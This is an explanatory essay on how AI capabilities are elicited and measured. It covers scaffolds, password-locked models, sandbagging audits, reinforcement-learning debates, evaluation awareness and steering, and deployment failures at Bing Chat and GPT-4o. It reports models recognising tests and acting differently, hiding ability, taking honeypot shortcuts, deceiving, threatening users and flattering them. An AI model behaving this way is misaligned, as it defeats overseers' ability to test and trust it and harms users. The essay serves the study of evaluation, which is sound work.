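Five extra points may be much harder to gain on one benchmark than on another, so they needed a common unit. They chose compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and an enhancement then raises its score from p to p*. Let C′ be the compute the developer would have needed to reach p* without the enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is

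C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raises the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps before answering, is a simple example. On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored 29.9 per cent with this prompting, while PaLM with 540 billion scored 17.9 per cent without it. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times training tokens, and Google trained both models on the same 780 billion tokens, so the smaller model beat one that had taken about 9 times as much compute (540/62). By the same reasoning, the gain is equivalent to more than 67 times the compute on a task of joining the last letters of names, but much smaller on several other tests.

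Sometimes there is no suitable pair of models to compare. In one case, OpenAI's researchers had a model pick the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Training it to judge each step instead of only the final answer raised the score by about 8 points. A model with 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, and calculated that the 8-point improvement was equivalent to using about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

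The table gives an example of each of their five kinds of enhancement.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and a calendar | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | More than 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
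| Scaffolding | A program that has the model explore several courses of action and reflect on its failures | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing a solution | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | More than 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Better data | Training a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

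Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The further training typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. One per cent of that is $500,000 and 0.01 per cent is $5,000. Many people who could not afford to train such a model could therefore afford to improve one.

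The individual figures are rough, and several are probably too high. The researchers ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reason to choose benchmarks on which their methods did well. Google had also trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size. A better-trained version would have scored higher without written steps, which would have made the steps look less valuable. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation for chain of thought with newer models, they found smaller gains.

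A huge gain can also mean that extra compute barely helps on that test. The straight-line method gave a gain of 1.2 million for one Google model on competition mathematics, and the researchers call some of these estimates implausibly high. They estimated a gain of more than 3,900 from OpenAI's training of InstructGPT, based on human judges' comparisons of its answers with those of other models. But OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please such judges, and it did no better than before on many standard language tests.

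Nobody can safely multiply the gains together either. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each further enhancement adds less on the same task, but they found few studies that measured enhancements both separately and in combination. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis as part of SaferAI's work on risk assessment, tried to estimate how fast the gains grow over time but got only very rough figures. They concluded that the question needs experiments, preferably on dangerous abilities themselves.

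Part of the gain also comes from outside the model. A calculator supplies arithmetic that the model lacks, and a small model that learns from a larger one's explanations may acquire an ability it never had. The compute-equivalent gain therefore measures how much a finished model's performance can improve, whether through new abilities or ones it already had. The distinction matters less when deciding whether to release a model, since a user can do harm with either kind. Davidson and colleagues advise developers to test with the best enhancements available and still leave a margin for those not yet invented.

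### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024 METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, reported the kind of experiment that Davidson and colleagues had called for. METR ran a series of GPT-4 agents on the same tasks, changing the model's post-training and the scaffold step by step.

The researchers assembled 195 tasks in 12 groups, some of their own and some from public benchmarks. The tasks included repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service, solving programming puzzles, answering hard science questions with a browser, and estimating a quantity without the internet. The researchers had not used any of these tasks to develop the agents. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which was intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need.

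They built four scaffolds:

- The basic one gave the model a short prompt and let it run commands and Python programs.
- The chat version did the same through OpenAI's own format for conversations and tools.
- The "all tools" version added web browsing, file editing, vision and aids to structured reasoning.
- The most elaborate one also generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one that a second model rated highest. That second model had learned from 8,947 human ratings.

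To measure the effect of OpenAI's post-training, the researchers used the basic scaffold with the raw version of GPT-4, the first released version and the June 2023 update. They then kept the June version and improved the scaffold.

| Model and scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4, basic scaffold | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, basic scaffold | 30% (± 6) |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, most elaborate scaffold | 38% (± 6) |

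OpenAI's post-training raised the score by about 25 points, comparable to what METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate agent. METR's own work on the scaffold added another 8 points, but this gain was not statistically significant. If we treat the two scores as independent, the margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 8.5 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to twice as large.

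The experiment supports both those who worry about hidden ability and those who think the worry is exaggerated. A tester who had only the raw model would have reported 5 per cent for a system that could do six times as well after further training. Such training can take little compute; for InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues put it at about 0.3 per cent of the amount used to train the original model. Anyone who steals or downloads a raw model could try to train it further in the same way.

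A group of specialists tried hard to improve a model that OpenAI had already trained well, and achieved little. METR took this as tentative evidence that dramatically increasing such a model's abilities is not easy. Changing a scaffold can also easily make the results worse. METR noted that two popular public scaffolds of 2023, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than its own basic one with the same model.

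METR gives reasons why the differences it measured might be too large. The researchers chose tasks of a difficulty that suited these agents, and for some groups of tasks they first checked that an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo could complete at least one. Tasks with a wider range of difficulty would probably have shown smaller differences. The researchers also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5 per cent figure may understate what it could do.

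There are also reasons to think the figures are too low. Most of the tasks did not involve dangerous abilities. OpenAI had less reason to improve those abilities, so they might have more room to rise. The researchers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed a limited form of training, and they left out several obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on human demonstrations. METR itself expected that substantial room for improvement remained.

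The small second gain also reflects only the methods known in early 2024, just as the plateau in GPT-3's multiplication scores reflected only prompts without worked steps. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's 2024 work for the claim that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the version of the model does. This experiment supports a weaker claim, since OpenAI's post-training had about the same effect as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and the better scaffolds had a smaller effect.

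### Abilities hidden on purpose

METR could measure how much its scaffolds added, but not how much they missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues hid an ability themselves, so they could measure what a method missed. AuditBench later did much the same with behaviours.

The researchers started with a capable model, such as a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model. They fine-tuned it on examples that paired prompts containing a password with good answers, and all other prompts with answers from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model. The resulting model writes good programs only when the prompt contains the password. The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they knew how well the model did with it, they could calculate how much of the ability each method failed to recover.

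They count an ability as the model's own only if a prompt can bring it out without supplying it. For example, a request to act as a professional translator meets this condition, but a prompt that includes a French–English dictionary does not.

In programming and competition mathematics, further training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a whole solution. Training on one branch of mathematics also restored performance in the others. To the researchers' surprise, training on one subject sometimes restored performance in another even when they had locked the two with different passwords. Training on a subject they had not locked restored much less performance.

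The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on solutions from a mediocre model, it outperformed the mediocre model but often remained far below its full ability, however many solutions they supplied. They point out that this weakens the conclusions of some pre-release tests. Anthropic, for example, had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. If Claude 3 was more capable than the earlier model, this training might not have shown by how much.

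A tester who doesn't know the right method may write demonstrations that leave it out. One worked solution might have shown OpenAI that GPT-3 could do arithmetic step by step. Fine-tuning experiments by Nye and colleagues suggest that examples with only the answers probably would not have.

Testers often lack good demonstrations, especially of tasks that people cannot do well. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise a good answer. In one version, they had the model produce 640 solutions, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's ability to write programs and explain mistakes in code. It worked badly on mathematics because the locked model, imitating a very weak one, almost never wrote a correct solution for the training to reward.

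Real hidden abilities may well be harder to find than these planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before they hid it, so it may have been unusually easy to recover. In a toy experiment, they trained small models from the start to hide an ability, and unlocking it took two to four times as many demonstrations. A real model may also have no trace of the right behaviour for reinforcement learning to build on. They also did not test what a model might gain from tools or scaffolds.

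*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team fine-tuned five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify those models. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden performance, but training on a single correct demonstration consistently did.

This training sometimes also raised the scores of models in which nobody had hidden anything. That was a false alarm for the team trying to identify models with something hidden, but it may be the more important result for a developer who wants to know what an ordinary model can do, because it suggests that the earlier test understated the model's ability. The training might instead have taught those models something new, and a higher score alone does not show which happened.

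The failure rates from both experiments, like those from AuditBench, apply only to what someone planted. The testers also had a task for measuring performance, so the results reveal little about an ability no tester has thought of.

### Step-by-step reasoning becomes a trained skill

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of a series of models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Players in 2020 had needed the right prompt to make a model write out its steps, but o1-preview did so without one.

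This removed one way to underestimate a model but made the new models harder to test. METR reported that o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini, did not outperform the best public model it had evaluated, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

OpenAI's *o1 system card*, the company's report on its tests before release, gives the reasons. The outside testers received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and tested them until 9 September. With a simple scaffold, the models struggled to use tools and respond to feedback, and o1-preview scored below existing public models. Yet the testers found the new models better than the public ones at writing code in one go, making sensible plans and suggesting corrections.

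The testers therefore changed the scaffold to suit the new models, for example by letting o1-preview advise other models and choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model in the comparison. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. The common scaffold had put the newest model at a disadvantage, even though using one scaffold for every model can seem the fairest way to compare them.

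The testers did not name an upper limit because the models seemed strong at reasoning and planning, a little work on the scaffold had raised their scores substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. Only a small share of the failures seemed to reflect basic limits of the models. The testers believed that more computation or a little fine-tuning would improve performance further.

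This is a good example of how to report an inconclusive test. The score was still rising after a few days of work, so it was a poor estimate of the maximum, though a reader who saw only that it matched an existing public model's score might have been reassured. The testers could not yet say how much higher o1-preview could score, but that doesn't show it had dangerous abilities.

The model also changed during testing. OpenAI measured its hacking skills with contest challenges, allowing 12 attempts at each and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. A near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7 per cent of high-school-level challenges and 2.5 per cent of professional-level ones, while the final version solved 43.0 and 7.3 per cent. Neither solved any at college level. The difference didn't change OpenAI's rating of the risk as low, but it would have if the threshold had been between the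 two results.

Most of the solutions to the professional challenges were shortcuts the contest's organisers had not foreseen. The organisers had designed one challenge to require an advanced programming technique, but the model solved it with a simpler one. Test designers can therefore misjudge which abilities a test requires, as well as which abilities the model has.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

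The success of o1 and similar models raised the question of whether their training was, in Li and Liu's terms, elicitation or creation. If it was elicitation, a patient tester could have found the same abilities in the base model, but if it was creation, a model's limits depend on training that someone may do after the test.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It measures reliability when k is one, but comes closer to measuring all the problems the model can solve when k is in the hundreds.

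An invented example shows why the two can differ. Suppose a base model can solve 80 per cent of the problems in a test, each with a 5 per cent chance per attempt. After training, it can solve only 60 per cent of them, but each with a 60 per cent chance per attempt. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 4 per cent and the trained model 36 per cent. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model scores almost 80 per cent, while the trained model cannot exceed 60 per cent.

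Yue and colleagues found this pattern in tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters beat its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

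A model with hundreds of attempts might sometimes hit the right number by luck, so the researchers read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had sound reasoning. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of checks. The researchers gave the base models no worked examples, so these models might have done even better with some.

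Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without training the model at all. They changed only how the software picks its output. If the model gives a complete answer x the probability p(x), their method aims to pick it with a probability proportional to

p(x)⁴.

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 per cent. After the change, the most likely answer gets about 61 per cent and the others about 19 per cent each. A common setting called low temperature instead applies the same power to each token separately. If the two 30 per cent answers start with the same token, low temperature picks that token about 84 per cent of the time, so the model gives the 40 per cent answer less often.

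The software cannot calculate p(x)⁴ for every possible answer, so it revises a draft instead. It picks a random point in the draft and has the model rewrite everything after that point. It then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions, and tends to keep the more probable one. It does this without being given the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of problems that the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with a single final answer.

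| Method | Competition mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 |

The method produced about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. It came within 4 points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and did slightly better on programming, although the reinforcement learning model had been trained only on mathematics. Low temperature alone added 19 of the 25 points gained on mathematics, so part of what looks like better reasoning is the result of correcting a poor default setting. Even so, testers who used ordinary sampling would have missed a third of what this model could solve with another method.

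*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model solved after reinforcement learning but had failed before it when always choosing the most likely next token. Given 64 random attempts at each problem, the model before reinforcement learning solved all 29, and on average 23.5 per cent of its attempts were correct. The training had mostly made correct answers more common. But the researchers also found that, while short training mainly improved the format of the answers, longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

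Standard training rarely goes further, plausibly because the model learns from its own successful attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If it solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and makes eight attempts in each round, more than 99 per cent of rounds contain no correct answer to reward. The paper argues that training with a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond what its base version can reach. It proposes testing whether problems that the base model failed to solve in a large number of attempts become solvable in the same number after training.

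A model can gain ability by learning from a stronger one. Yue and colleagues tested a model that had learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and it did better than its base model however many attempts the two were allowed. They left open whether much more reinforcement learning would also add ability. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest systems, whose developers use far more computation.

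Even while the dispute continues, developers can use hundreds of attempts by the base model as an early indication of what later training might make reliable, provided a program can check the answers. Testing the finished model with one attempt per problem can miss problems it solves only rarely, including some that the base model solved more often. This matters most when a company also publishes the base model, because users can then train it differently.

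### Scores that depend on the scaffold and the budget

Once models wrote out their reasoning by default, a tester's choice of scaffold and budget mattered more, because a larger budget now allowed longer reasoning as well as more attempts.

Using more compute to run a finished model can raise its score as much as a much bigger training run. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs for each problem and submitted at most ten. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat one with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. The larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. A company that tested the small model with a thousand candidates would therefore have badly underestimated what someone could do with it by generating a million.

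Few users will pay for a million attempts at an ordinary programming problem, but the cost is less likely to deter an attacker who needs only one success. The attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. That is easy for a program meant to break into a computer, which can be run to see if it works, and much harder for instructions that have to be tested in a laboratory.

Testers can increase the token budget until the score stops rising, but this shows the limit only for the scaffold they used. METR did this in its GPT-4 experiment, where performance had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. Karan and Du found that accuracy hardly improved after ten rounds of rewriting. Another scaffold might get better results from the same budget, just as o1-preview improved when the testers changed how they used it.

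Gringras and Salahshoor use rough estimates to illustrate how losses in performance compound. The largest losses come from a weaker scaffold, which keeps 53 per cent of the performance, and from a change labelled as tools, which keeps 69 per cent. Multiplying these by their other factors leaves about 12 per cent. Both comparisons also changed the model, so the figure is a better guide to how far a careless test of an old model can fall short than to the elicitation gap in any one model.

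Testers have limited time as well as limited budgets. When METR evaluated models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba in 2025, it allowed DeepSeek-R1 up to 8 million tokens per run, 16 times its limit for GPT-4 a year earlier. It allowed most of the others 2 million, and expected that a higher limit would not have helped them much, except possibly Qwen2.5-72B. But its staff spent only about one working day eliciting each model's abilities, less than for some earlier models, and warned that other scaffolds might do much better. DeepSeek had published R1's parameters, so anyone could spend longer looking for a better scaffold.

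## 2024–2026: models that recognise a test

More tokens and better scaffolds make a test a closer measure of a model's real ability only if the model treats the test like any other task. In 2024, Anthropic reported that during an information-finding exercise, Claude 3 Opus had begun to reason unprompted about being tested (*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, 2025). Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness", whether the model states it or only registers it internally.

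A test predicts behaviour in use only if the model behaves alike in both. Imagine a model that breaks a rule 1 per cent of the time when it believes someone is testing it and 10 per cent of the time otherwise. It recognises 80 per cent of tests, and it mistakes 5 per cent of real tasks for tests. It then breaks the rule at these rates:

in tests: 0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 10% = 2.8%

in use: 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%

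A tester who runs a million such tests will measure the first figure very precisely but still underestimate the second by a factor of more than three. The problem is milder in Srivastava's example of a car that fails in snow, because a few of the tests might take place in snow. If a model misbehaves only when it does not detect a test, and it detects every test, then none of the tests contains the trigger, and running more of them does not reduce Srivastava's minimum error.

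Most of the research concerns alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But a model that recognises a test of its abilities might also do badly on purpose, and its score would then understate what it can do.

### How to tell whether a model has noticed

The simplest method is to have a reader, usually a second model following a written rubric, check the model's chain of thought. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) covers hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" as well as confident ones. This method misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down, and it can miss written recognition if the wording is strange.

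A tester can also ask the model directly whether it recognises a test. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 transcripts of alignment tests, and it often identified their exact purpose. This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considers the possibility unprompted.

The third method uses a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes distinguished the two in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This score means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe rates the test prompt higher more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. However, the probe may be detecting some other difference between the prompts, such as tidier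 formatting, and the model may not use the distinction when it answers.

### What developers found in their own models

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported how OpenAI's o3 changed during a stage of reinforcement learning that improved its abilities, before any training in safe behaviour. The share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although OpenAI had not used alignment tests in this stage of training. The model never wrote this in tests of ability.

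OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied the same training run with a broader measure. It defines metagaming as reasoning about how someone grades, rewards or monitors a task when the task doesn't mention this. In one test, the model had to answer a survey privately and then give a safety board a copy of its answers. Its reasoning mentioned a possible "hidden evaluation" that would compare the two. A model can reason like this without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what earns the reward. The reasoning may also use unusual terms. As training went on, the model increasingly wrote of "watchers" and a "scoreboard", terms that the researchers found only after a lot of manual reading.

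Metagaming became more common in tests of both ability and alignment, even where the model's reasoning did not get longer. OpenAI's later alignment training did not reliably remove it. In an impossible programming task, the rate of metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent in the released o3. In another test it rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, while misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

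The results were much better, but harder to interpret, on a test of whether o3 would falsify a log. After the later training, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent and misaligned actions from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the training had given o3 better reasons to behave well or had taught it not to write down its reasoning about the grader.

In real use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of OpenAI's own conversations with Codex, its programming tool, and about 0.03 per cent of ChatGPT's replies.

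Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for cases where the model recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic used an activation verbaliser, which turns a model's internal activity into a short text description, on automated audits in which invented users and companies put the model in difficult situations. After the audits that mentioned testing were removed, 83.0 per cent of the remaining turns showed no sign of recognition and 9.4 per cent showed ambiguous signs. In the other 7.6 per cent, the model recognised the test, mostly without mentioning it. In one audit, a customer of a fictional credit union hinted at suicide. The model offered a crisis line and reasoned about a person in distress, while the verbaliser's description included the words "AI safety test scenario".

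The tool might report recognition even where there is none, so Anthropic also ran it on 465 transcripts of its staff's real programming sessions. It flagged seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3 per cent). This control is useful but imperfect, because routine programming looks much less like a test than a conversation about suicide does. A probe built for the same purpose agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, so at least one of them must often be wrong.

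How often models mention being tested is a poor guide to whether they are recognising tests more often. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, but that further analysis suggested it could often tell a test from real use without saying so (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic also reported that the later Claude Sonnet 5 said it recognised a test significantly more often than earlier models did.

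Other measures also point to an increase in evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. In November 2026 Anthropic reported evaluation awareness in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures are not comparable with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which counts single turns and comes from a different method.

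The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that reliable "pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. It also warned that "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". The findings above support that conclusion well but the warning less so, since most of them concern how models tend to behave rather than what they can do.

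### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model that recognises a test may behave no differently, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already be keeping to the limit. To find out whether recognition affects behaviour, researchers change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and observe what it does.

The easiest way to make a model recognise a test is to tell it that it is in one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a test that leaves a forbidden shortcut open. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when told in one added line that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds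 up, a tester using an obvious honeypot would see only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating.

In a larger experiment, researchers in India gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. Telling a model that someone might monitor its answers, rather than that nobody would, changed how often it followed the rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, according to Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. Real tests seldom include such a plain statement about monitoring, so these figures show how much a belief about monitoring can matter but don't measure how much it distorts an ordinary test.

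Researchers can also change the belief from inside, a method called steering. They record the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts that differ in whether an agent knows it is in a test, and subtract one from the other. This gives a direction, v. While the model runs, they replace its activity h with

h + λv.

A negative λ suppresses the idea of being tested. When Anthropic did this to an early version of Mythos Preview, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more. Most of the increase came from helping users with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the steered model still behaved better than the ordinary Claude Opus 4.6. According to a summary by AllThings.How, suppressing recognition in the later Opus 4.7 increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

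Steering can go wrong if the direction v also contains something else, such as general caution. Anthropic's comparison with random directions shows that the effect doesn't come only from disturbing the network, but it cannot show that v contains only the idea of a test.

OpenAI found a distortion in the opposite direction. Its researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs and only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

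This is probably because the models often misjudged what the test was for. They respected the warning in 61.3 per cent of runs where they guessed the test's purpose correctly, but in 22.8 per cent of runs where they thought it was checking whether they would resist malicious instructions planted in their material. A model that mistakes the warning for such an instruction presumably thinks it should ignore it. The wrong guess may not be the whole cause, because an unclear warning could lead to both a wrong guess and bad behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen also acknowledge that they matched tests to real cases only approximately.

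*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) draws a similar distinction between models that think a user is testing their abilities and models that think the user is testing what they will refuse. It reports that models with the first belief are more likely to comply with the request. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering a model towards flattery raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming did. A model that recognises a test may therefore be trying to give the tester what he seems to want, with no hidden aim. The test result is misleading either way, and a developer who doesn't know what the model thinks is being tested can't tell whether the result is too good or too bad.

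### Attempts to repair the tests

The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, but testers have to keep doing this because a setting that convinced one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Infobae reports that OpenAI found each generation better at noticing made-up data, contrived obstacles and inconsistent replies from tools.

Developers therefore also build tests from records of real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are much closer to real work than an invented story about a falsified log. But a program still has to simulate the tools' replies, and a model can notice when those replies are inconsistent. Old tasks also can't include a kind of use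 that nobody has tried yet.

A tester could tell the model that it isn't in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried this on a model made for the purpose, much as other researchers had planted hidden abilities. The model produced a certain marker more often when the prompt called the situation an evaluation. When a sentence in the prompt denied this, the marker almost never appeared. Saying that the model was in deployment had much less effect, perhaps because developers can also test a model that is already in use. Steering worked less well than the denial. Other models may not respond the same way to this denial, especially if developers use it often.

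Developers can use internal measurements to flag results they should distrust, and these measurements are becoming more necessary. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. But flagging a result is of limited use without an estimate of how evaluation awareness affected it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, since the experiments on Fable 5.2 and the Codex models found distortions in opposite directions.

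Training a model not to recognise tests is risky. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if a model is penalised when a probe or a reader of its reasoning detects this recognition, the recognition may just become harder to detect. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic instead allows the model to say that it suspects a test, and asks it to behave the same whether or not it suspects one. If training achieved this, recognising a test would do no harm. A developer can check by changing the model's belief about whether it is being tested and seeing whether its behaviour changes, although the check is only as good as the method used to change the belief.

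OpenAI now measures alignment with a mixture of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and automated auditors that search for failures (OpenAI, *How we measure alignment*, 2026). In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to place staff at OpenAI for six weeks to assess how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

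## 2023–2026: behaviour that appeared only in use

Experiments with planted abilities measure how often a search fails, but they don't show which mistakes companies make with real products. Five episodes between February 2023 and July 2026 give a better idea of those mistakes. They are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they don't show how often testing fails. They are more useful for working out why it failed and whether a test someone could reasonably have run would have caught the problem.

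### Bing Chat, February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an early version of GPT-4, to a limited number of users. Microsoft had tested it extensively, but within about a week users were posting conversations in which it insulted or threatened them. It argued with one man who had asked for cinema times about what year it was. In a conversation of about two hours, it told Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

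Microsoft blamed the length of the conversations. It said that after 15 or more questions Bing Chat could become repetitive or answer in a tone it had not intended. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day.

Length matters partly because a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong. If each exchange has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a quarrel, the chance of at least one quarrel is 2.5 per cent over five exchanges and 22 per cent over 50. The real effect was probably stronger, because once the text contains a few hostile lines, the model is likely to produce more.

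A feasible test would probably have caught this. Microsoft could have paid people to hold a few hundred long conversations, some of them argumentative, or had a second model play the user. Testers would have needed some imagination to reproduce Roose's conversation, since he had encouraged the chatbot to talk about its darker wishes, but the man who wanted cinema times had given it no such encouragement. People already knew that language models could write hostile text, but Microsoft had misjudged how readily this one would do so with ordinary users.

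### The GPT-4o update, April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the update had passed. OpenAI ran sets of test questions on mathematics, programming and conversation. It ran safety tests, mostly for harm that a malicious user might do. Its specialists spent time talking to the model. Finally, in an A/B test, it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

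The model did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the specialists felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of the tests required before a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it and its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few specialists' unease and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

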